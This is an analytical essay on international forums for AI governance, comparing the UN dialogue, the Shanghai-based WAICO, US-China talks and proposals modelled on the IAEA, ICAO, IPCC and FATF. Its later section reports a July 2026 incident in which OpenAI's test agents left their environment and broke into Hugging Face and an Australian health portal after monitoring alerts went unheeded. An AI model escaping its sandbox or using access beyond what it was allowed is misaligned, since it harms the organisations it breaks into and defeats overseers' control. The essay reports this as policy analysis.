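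There are good reasons to keep China out of some of this work. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology can itself be dangerous, and the network's other members are mostly American allies that already share secrets. But if China and the network develop separate methods, officials on each side could truthfully say that a model had passed their tests without knowing what the other side meant by a pass.

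### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO, which is expected to have its headquarters there.

WAICO is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication. Its founders include Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela, but not the United States. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and Xi presented it as part of a fairer system of global AI governance.

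The pledges Xi made at the launch suggest what most founders hope to gain. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and provide an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. A government could get almost everything on offer without discussing frontier models, although the plans do include security. Xi promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and a Chinese action plan published at the conference lists security governance among eight areas of work.

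Neither Caixin Global nor Tanner and colleagues mention a voting rule in their accounts of the launch. The rule would show how much power China is prepared to share. If WAICO works by consensus, Brazil could block a text that China wanted, whereas under a simple majority China would need 14 other founders to support it. The rule may matter less than money, because a member that hosts the staff and pays for most of the training will have plenty of influence however the others vote.

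WAICO is in tension with China's position that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance. In September 2026, a reporter raised a similar issue, asking foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether China's new dialogue with the United States meant a change of policy. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly. By this reasoning, other channels can exist alongside the main one, and China can make the same argument for WAICO.

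António Guterres attended the signing, which helps China's case. He praised Chinese developers for publishing their models openly and said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. He evidently preferred to treat the organisation as a partner. But the arrangement also gives China a choice that smaller countries lack. It can take a subject to the General Assembly when it wants a large majority behind it, or to Shanghai when it wants more control over the agenda.

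### The American and Chinese dialogue

The United States and China held bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the two sides did not agree on a second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

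The next attempt began in trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry said that round of talks included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

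Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical apart from one term.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
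|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

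"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text did not use it, and neither did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is probably harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the American term did not cover it.

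Both versions had the same larger gaps. Berkowitz points out that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). For example, the agreement does not settle whether the United States would have to tell China about an incident like the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which harmed no Chinese system but could be repeated in a Chinese laboratory.

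Both governments also have reasons to keep quiet. An alert would reveal to a rival that a leading developer had lost control of something, and might show how the developer's system worked. It could also look like a trick or an excuse for a deliberate attack. These are reasons to define the channel in detail before anyone needs it.

### What happened in November

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the talks had still not taken place.

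Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and discussed AI. They and their officials then gave three different accounts of the result.

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).
- Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
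- The Chinese account has Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump calling for more cooperation on "super intelligence". It mentions no agreement on guardrails or military AI (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

The leaders exchanged views on AI in November, as both governments had promised, but none of the three accounts mentions a separate session between officials, a shared method for testing models or a working alert channel. Specialists may also have met privately, and governments have good reasons not to publish everything about such talks. But the public record is closer to a statement of intent than to the technical exchange Bessent had described.

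The military agreement, if China sees it as one, is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but quite loose. Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a commander could approve an operation and then let machines choose every target. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The spoken understanding with China evidently constrained the United States much less than a treaty would have, since it had no published text and no means of checking compliance.

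The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Afterwards, Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At APEC, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

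Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on crisis management might make the US-China relationship more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). This is plausible, but it depends on the officials actually meeting. So far most of the visible progress on AI has come from the leaders, and a dialogue that relies on two presidents getting along could end quickly.

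### Coalitions of like-minded states

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. In June 2026, three months before that year's General Assembly, ten new partners joined at its second summit, in Washington, bringing it to 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues list the new partners as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

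The State Department offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements to fund the coalition's practical projects. The first is for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama. This work could matter for frontier AI, because developers cannot train large models without advanced chips. However, it is not a dialogue about frontier risk, and the members' agreement on who should supply the industry does not cover what the industry may safely build.

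The G7 is a smaller and older club, but its small size did not guarantee attention to frontier risk. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders in Évian. The AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and how to share information about incidents, but the AI commitments in the declarations focused on children, including action against AI-generated abuse images. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had released a new version of the process's company questionnaire less than three weeks earlier.

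By the time leaders met in New York in September, the United States had a coalition for supplying AI and promoting its use. The main proposals on frontier risk that week came from the Security Council's briefers and individual governments such as Britain's.

Countries can join more than one of these groups, even though the groups' sponsors are rivals. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. El Salvador joined Pax Silica and co-chaired the UN's dialogue less than two weeks later. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO while they were candidates to join the OECD. A middle-sized country can get training from one group, investment from another and a vote from a third, and has little reason to choose between them until someone forces it to.

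### What choosing the guests achieved

| Forum | Both powers present? | Gain from choosing participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Yes, but China was outside the testing group and did not sign in Seoul | A clear focus on frontier risk and specific company pledges | Most countries had no say, and later hosts could drop the subject |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | Yes | Many more countries took part | Frontier risk became a minor theme |
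| International AI Safety Report | At first; the United States did not back the second edition | Writers with the right expertise and control of their text | No official duty on anyone to respond |
| Network of institutes | No China | Trust, technical staff and, for some members, access to unreleased models | No common test with Chinese developers |
| WAICO | No United States | Training and a larger role for its founders | The country with most of the leading developers is absent |
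| US–China dialogue | Yes | Quick agreement on an incident channel | No other country has a voice, and the terms are vague |
| Pax Silica | No China | Coordinated supply chains and funding | Little attention to what models can do |

No forum in the table has everything needed to address frontier risk. The institutes have the best technical access but do not include China. The bilateral dialogue includes both governments but has not yet shown that it has the technical staff. Bletchley came closest to combining technical access with China's participation, but even there Sunak discussed testing without China present.

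The bilateral dialogue is the best test of whether agreement is easier among fewer states. UN members dropped a plan for sharing incident reports in 2025, but the two governments agreed on something similar within a week. This suggests that having fewer states helps. But the two did not agree on issues where rivals stand to lose by agreeing, such as what each must disclose, and the absence of the other 191 states did not help with those.

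### Do these forums weaken the UN?

Supporters of the UN reasonably complain that each new forum draws on the same limited supply of ministers, specialists and money, and that a powerful government has less reason to improve the UN if it can get what it wants elsewhere. When discussions move elsewhere, poorer countries also lose the right to speak and vote that they have in the General Assembly. At a summit they depend on the host, and they are not present in talks between the United States and China.

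The United States took part in the Geneva dialogue at a working level, according to Tanner and colleagues, who record that Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth. It sent the treasury secretary and then the president to its talks with China on AI two months later. Aneja and Gupta's complaint that the United States was absent from Geneva is therefore not entirely correct, but the difference in rank gives it some support.

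The United States might not have sent more senior people to Geneva even without other forums, because its objections to the UN go well beyond AI. The UN's own members left early warnings and incident reporting out of the new bodies' mandates in 2025, so the UN can hardly have lost those functions to other forums.

Some of the outside work has helped the UN. The International AI Safety Report gave the Scientific Panel a body of evidence and an experienced co-chair, and Guterres has used summits and the WAICO launch to argue for a UN fund. The defence is therefore fairly strong for frontier risk, where the UN had little to lose. It is weaker for development, because WAICO plans to train officials from many of the countries that the UN's capacity-building network is meant to serve, and a donor that pays for training in Shanghai may give less to the UN.

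Countries outside the private arrangements could be harmed most. Under the new channel, the United States might warn China about an agent like the one that got into an Australian government database, but the agreement would not oblige either country to warn Australia. Other countries would need separate promises from both governments, and most have little to offer in return.

The United States and China could reduce this problem by publishing their definition of a serious incident once they have one. The co-chairs of the UN dialogue in May 2027 would then have wording that both powers had accepted, much as the G20 had the OECD's principles in 2019. If the two governments keep the definition private, the other 191 members may have to write their own without knowing whether it matches.

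## Institutions proposed as models for AI, 2020 to 2026

The summits, the testing network and the Shanghai organisation each began with a government that wanted a forum and had the means to start one. Academics instead ask what institution AI would need, then look for an existing one to copy. They started before most diplomats had heard of frontier AI, and their proposals have changed a good deal since.

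### One central body or many

In 2020 the main question was whether AI needed a global institution of its own. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed one in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an intergovernmental organisation that would start as a forum for discussion and gain regulatory powers as support grew. They thought a body with binding powers would suit the problem better, but that governments would not yet accept one.

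Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how central and scattered institutions had worked in fields such as trade and the environment. The best argument they found for a central body is its power. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacement chemicals that turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and its members took almost three decades to correct this. A single body is also cheaper for small countries, which can send one delegation instead of five.

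One argument against a central body is that it can be slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38%. A central body may also be easier for companies to influence, because they have only one place to lobby, and its public failure could discredit better attempts later. Cihon and colleagues therefore warn that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

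They also describe a trade-off in which strict rules keep states out and a wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Their example is the Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators dropped most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The UN's AI negotiations of 2025 fit this pattern better than they fit the warning about speed. The UN's 193 members went from first consultations to a resolution in about seven months, faster than the 19 trading countries of 1947, but the resolution places no obligations on developers.

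Cihon and colleagues took no side and recommended watching whether the existing bodies began to coordinate. They added that the real problem might be geopolitical, in which case the same rivals would continue their disagreements in a new organisation. The United States reversed its position between 2024 and 2025 while UN rules stayed the same, which supports that suspicion.

### Four institutions for different jobs

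By mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT, heads of government were discussing AI and researchers were asking which jobs an international institution should do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight such jobs, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four possible institutions. The paper's authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

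| Proposed institution | Job | Existing models | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts on opportunities and risks | The climate panel (IPCC) | Little settled science; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The agencies for aviation and nuclear energy; the Financial Action Task Force | Standards take longer to write than models take to build; states may not join |
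| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Could spread dangerous capabilities; access is of little use without skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and models for safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access; draws safety researchers away from them |

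Separating these jobs makes sense because they need different members. Scientists can assess risks without the support of every government, but a standards organisation can do little about frontier risk unless the countries with leading developers belong to it. Sharing technology could give other countries a reason to accept the standards.

Three years later, the UN panel resembles the proposed commission, and the Shanghai organisation plans to offer some of the training that the collaborative would need. The network of testing institutes works jointly on safety but does not pool computing power. Nobody has created the governance organisation, the only one of the four meant to write rules for developers.

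### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for such an organisation. Its proposed International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how countries regulate frontier AI, then check whether each country had adopted the necessary laws and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI if they came from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Countries that wanted to trade would therefore have a reason to seek certification.

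The standards might require licences for developers, for large data centres and for any model trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). National regulators would carry out the inspections. American officials would inspect OpenAI and Chinese officials would inspect DeepSeek, so neither company would have to show its methods to foreigners.

Punishing a country for breaking an agreement normally takes political will, and most governments would rather leave it to someone else. Under this plan, countries could lose their own certification if they failed to apply the trade bans, so punishment would be the default. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if one large market left.

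They also assumed that countries with leading AI developers would soon license those developers. The United States has instead invited developers to give it early access to new models, so it has no formal licensing system to certify. Border controls are also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft, which have to land somewhere, because models can be downloaded from abroad and customs officers cannot easily tell which AI helped to design a product.

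### Proposals before and after the American rejection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed five phases through which an international agency could grow out of existing cooperation. National safety institutes would test new models, build up their network, agree on common safeguards through the AI summits, start to monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Only countries that complied could import the best chips. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024, when such an agency was still conceivable, a year before the United States rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council. By the time the paper appeared online in July 2025, the summits had turned to other themes and the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name, which removed much of the basis for the second and third phases.

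Two months after the American speech, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a plan that does not depend on the UN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries would join the agreement, and powerful ones might later get a seat on the council. The agreement would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require only a licence. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

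Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China alone would probably last a couple of years. This is a good argument for starting with those two countries and then including others. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

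Other recent proposals also centre on the United States and China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a plan by Robinson that would have the UN convene a new AI agency by 2028 but begin with talks between the two countries. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI has an interest in a regulator led by its own government.

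The American rejection explains only part of this change. In 2023 Trager and colleagues already doubted that the organisation they proposed should belong to the UN, because the Security Council's permanent members wanted different things from AI regulation. The United States also objected to global control of AI as such, so moving the agency out of the UN doesn't fully address its objection. It might accept a body led by Washington more easily, but an effective one would still have to restrict American companies.

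*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors. Chesterman objects that showing why "we" need global governance does not explain why the governments and companies with real power would create it. He was the principal researcher for the UN's Advisory Body and recalls that in 2024 governments had neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious institution. He argues that major institutions usually follow disasters, as the UN followed the Second World War. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception because governments acted quickly on ozone, but they had a scientific consensus that does not exist for AI.

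### The four institutions most often copied

| | Nuclear: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Climate: Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Aviation: International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Money laundering: Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 178 states in 2024 | 195 governments | 193 states | About 40, including the United States and China |
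| Decisions | A board of 35, usually by majority, with ten seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology | All governments, by consensus | A council of 36 adopts standards by two-thirds | All members, by consensus |
| Secretariat | About 2,500 staff, based in Vienna | A small office in Geneva; unpaid scientists write the reports | Several hundred staff, based in Montreal | A small staff at the OECD in Paris |
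| Funding | Compulsory contributions, plus donations | Voluntary contributions | Compulsory contributions, plus donations | Members' contributions |
| Access to information | Inspections of nuclear sites and material | Existing research | Audits of national aviation authorities | Reviews of each country's laws and how well it enforces them |

The IAEA is the most popular model because it has inspectors. But under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they check that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose to. For frontier AI, the most important places to inspect would be in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with the kind of inspection that the IAEA has never been able to impose. The IAEA can refer serious violations to the Security Council, where both countries have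 a veto.

Critics add that nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, whereas governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this among the common objections, along with the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. The disagreement may be narrowing. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 article published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks.

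Another objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, and that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Both facts make large training projects easier to find, but an inspector would still need to know what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools for checking this, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how much computing a developer used, are not yet good enough for governments to rely on.

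ICAO avoids some of these problems because it inspects governments. It publishes how well each country oversees its airlines, and others decide how to respond. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines. ICAO can also organise help, as it did when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after an audit in 2016. The comparison with AI is weakest on the standards themselves. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash, and every government wants foreign planes to arrive safely. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to make a frontier model safe, and a government may see a rival's safety rules as a chance to get ahead.

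The American withdrawal order of January 2026 did not name ICAO, which is a UN agency, or the IAEA, which works closely with the UN. The United States evidently tolerates UN-linked bodies that do technical work it values and give it a seat on their governing bodies. That is mildly encouraging for an AI agency, though ICAO and the IAEA had decades to prove useful before the order.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best example of a small group whose rules spread. The G7 created it in 1989 with 16 members. It now has nine regional partner bodies, which review their own members against its standards, so more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to rules that about 40 members write. Kenya, for example, belongs to the regional body for eastern and southern Africa but not to the FATF. In 2024 the FATF put Kenya on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering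 and terrorist financing, which can make foreign banks more cautious about doing business there.

China joined the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 2007, so an organisation housed at the OECD can include both the United States and China as full members. But China joined 18 years after the FATF was founded, when other members had already written the basic rules. The FATF's leverage also depends on countries' need for access to the international banking system. It has put members such as Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list, but never the United States or China. Chips and cloud computing could give an AI body similar leverage over most countries, but much less over the United States and China, which lead the industry.

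### Line-by-line approval of a dangerous capability

In the climate panel's best-known procedure, governments approve its summaries line by line. Scientists assess existing research in a long report and draft a summary for policymakers, then meet government delegates for about a week to go through the draft. As Ho and colleagues explain, every amendment must be consistent with the full report. The scientists can therefore refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but they have a harder time resisting a deletion, because omitting a finding doesn't contradict the report.

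Suppose that the UN's Scientific Panel also needed governments' approval, and that its experts brought this invented finding to the meeting:

> Two models released this year, one American and one Chinese, can find and exploit unknown flaws in power-grid software without human help (high confidence). Developers should test for this ability before release.

| Who objects | Argument | Authors' response | Change |
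|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers' governments | The summary should assess the technology, not single out countries | The evidence does not require names here | "Some recent models" |
| A government with an old power grid | Naming the target could attract attackers | The full report covers other industrial software too | "Industrial software" |
| A government that doubts the danger | The evidence comes from tests, so confidence should be "medium" | It does come from tests, but many teams repeated them | "In tests" goes in; "high confidence" stays |
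| Several developing countries | The same ability could protect their networks | The full report supports this | A new sentence on defence |
| A government opposed to regulation | "Should" tells governments what policy to adopt | The panel may not prescribe policy | "Testing before release can detect this ability" |

Delegates would then approve something like this:

In tests, some recent models can find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software without human help (high confidence). The same ability can help defenders, but not all of them have access to it. Testing before release can detect this ability.

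Each change is defensible, and the summary keeps the central claim and its confidence level. But an electricity company could no longer tell from the summary which models to worry about, or that its own software was at risk. The full report would still contain these details, because governments do not edit it line by line, but far fewer officials would read it. Something similar happened in Berlin in 2014, when governments cut figures grouping countries' emissions by income from the summary of a climate report but left them in the full report.

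If one government rejects every version of a sentence, the climate panel's rules allow the others to approve it and record the disagreement. In practice, delegates try hard to reach consensus, and when talks run late into the night, the easiest way to reach it is often to delete the disputed sentence.

Time would be a bigger problem than wording. The climate panel's special report on 1.5°C of warming took two years to go from an approved outline to an approved summary, which was quick for the panel. Developers could replace both models several times in that period. The UN's experts published their brief on the escaped OpenAI agents about two months after the incident.

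The delay does have a benefit for governments. The United States and China would both have accepted that the capability exists, so either would find it awkward to call the finding alarmist a month later. In 1995 climate delegates argued at length over an adjective before agreeing that human influence on the climate was "discernible", and that cautious sentence gave the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol a common starting point. But approval does not bind a later government, and the United States included the climate panel on its withdrawal list of January 2026.

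Another reason the procedure suits climate science better than AI is that climate researchers publish most of their evidence. One recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Much of the best evidence on frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting each of the UN panel's working groups include up to three experts with ties to industry. These experts would know more about new models, but they might not be free to share what they knew, and other experts could reasonably question their independence.

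### Start small or start universal

One advantage of starting with a small group is speed. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could agree on minimum standards and use trade rules to bring in the rest. A small group can also share sensitive information more easily. If it shows that it is ready to go ahead alone, reluctant governments may prefer to join while they can still help write the rules.

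Proposals to start with a small group differ on which countries it should include. Belfield would begin with American allies, who trust each other, and leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan for a joint frontier AI project. Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers between them but little mutual trust. The FATF's success is evidence mainly for a club of allies, but its founders did not face a rival that could build a competing financial system, whereas China can already build frontier models and has started its own AI organisation. Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later, and this seems especially likely with China.

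Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that AI governance should start with a universal forum, because only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. They propose a single roadmap with six annexes, which governments would develop over the first two Global Dialogues. The annex on frontier models would set out common tests, risk categories and disclosure rules. The Scientific Panel and national regulators would help write it, so a smaller group would do the technical work on a task set by the universal forum.

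The authors warned in January 2026 against reducing the first dialogue to two days of scripted national statements, but much of the July meeting consisted of them. This does not prove the approach wrong, because the roadmap was meant to take until at least 2027. But the dialogue has no power to negotiate a roadmap, so supporters of the approach would first need the General Assembly to change the mandate.

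A universal body can still give a few members more say, as the IAEA and ICAO do through their boards. Trager and colleagues propose reserving seats on an AI board for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, so that membership would change as other countries caught up. Developing countries in the General Assembly would have to vote for an arrangement that gave the United States and China more influence than they had. They might agree in exchange for training and computing power. The IAEA similarly promotes civilian nuclear technology as well as inspecting it.

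The IAEA's history combines the two approaches. In early 1956 twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, drafted its statute. That October, 81 countries approved it at a conference at UN headquarters. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the conference as a precedent for AI. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Large countries outside the two blocs thus helped to write the text before the rest saw it, and the IAEA gained stronger powers only after most states had joined. Repeating this for AI would require the United States and China to draft a text together, but after their leaders met in November 2026, the two governments did not publish even a shared account of their talks.

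## What a forum for frontier risk would need

An international agency that could inspect frontier developers looks out of reach for now, so this section covers what a forum for talks would need. Governments can meet every year and issue a summary without learning anything new about frontier risk or changing what any developer does.

### A test of credibility

A frontier-risk dialogue is credible if it meets three conditions:

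- The states and developers that matter attend. In 2026 that means American and Chinese officials who can speak for their governments' AI policy, and the companies with the most capable models in both countries.
- Participants share information they would not publish, such as a worrying test result or an incident still under investigation.
- What they agree affects conduct. For example, a developer delays a release, or a government sends a warning it would otherwise have kept to itself.

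Anyone can check attendance from a list of participants. Information sharing is harder to observe, because a forum that does it well keeps the contents private, but members could at least publish how many confidential reports they received. Changes in conduct are the hardest to judge, since a company may announce a test it had already planned. A step against a company's commercial interest, such as postponing the release of a finished model, would be better evidence than a promise.

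This standard may be too strict for a new forum. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who have met a dozen times are more likely to believe each other's warnings, and nobody would see the benefit until an emergency. That justifies giving a forum a few years, but it could also excuse one that achieves nothing indefinitely. A fair compromise would be to expect the right people to attend from the start, some confidential sharing within about two years, and changes in conduct after that.

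The test also leaves out fairness. Two governments could meet all three conditions in private while every other country remained exposed to the same risks, so giving other states a say has to be a separate requirement.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

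| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission | Before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | Before |
| July | The agents broke into Hugging Face | Before |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible | 0 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report | 36 |
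| 20 September | American and Chinese negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents | 61 |
| 21 September | The Scientific Panel published its brief on the incident | 62 |
| 23 September | The Security Council met on frontier AI | 64 |
| 25–26 September | The White House and China's State Council announced the incident channel | 66–67 |

The May and June warnings come from OpenAI's own report, as summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An agent had been loose for about a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report cited in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

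OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most powerful models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

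American law helped even less, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition.

Australia fared worse. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had got into an Australian health statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Other countries could hardly expect better treatment than an American ally whose own database was involved.

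The last four events in the table fell within a week, about two months after the disclosure. The diplomatic calendar probably influenced this timing as much as the incident did. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, and the Scientific Panel released an unedited version of its brief to coincide with their arrival.

### What each forum could have done in the first week

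In the week after 21 July, governments elsewhere needed to know whether the agents had stopped, whether anyone had ordered the attack and which systems to check. The Global Dialogue could not have helped, because it had met two weeks earlier and would not meet again until May 2027. The Scientific Panel needs no government's approval to publish, so it could have released a short note on what was known, but it had no right to see either company's records. Its eventual brief drew on the companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and much of that evidence did not exist in July.

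The Security Council had the strongest formal powers. With nine votes, it could have met within days and invited OpenAI and Hugging Face to answer questions in private. But a government would have had to request the meeting, and others might have doubted that a break-in at one company threatened international peace.

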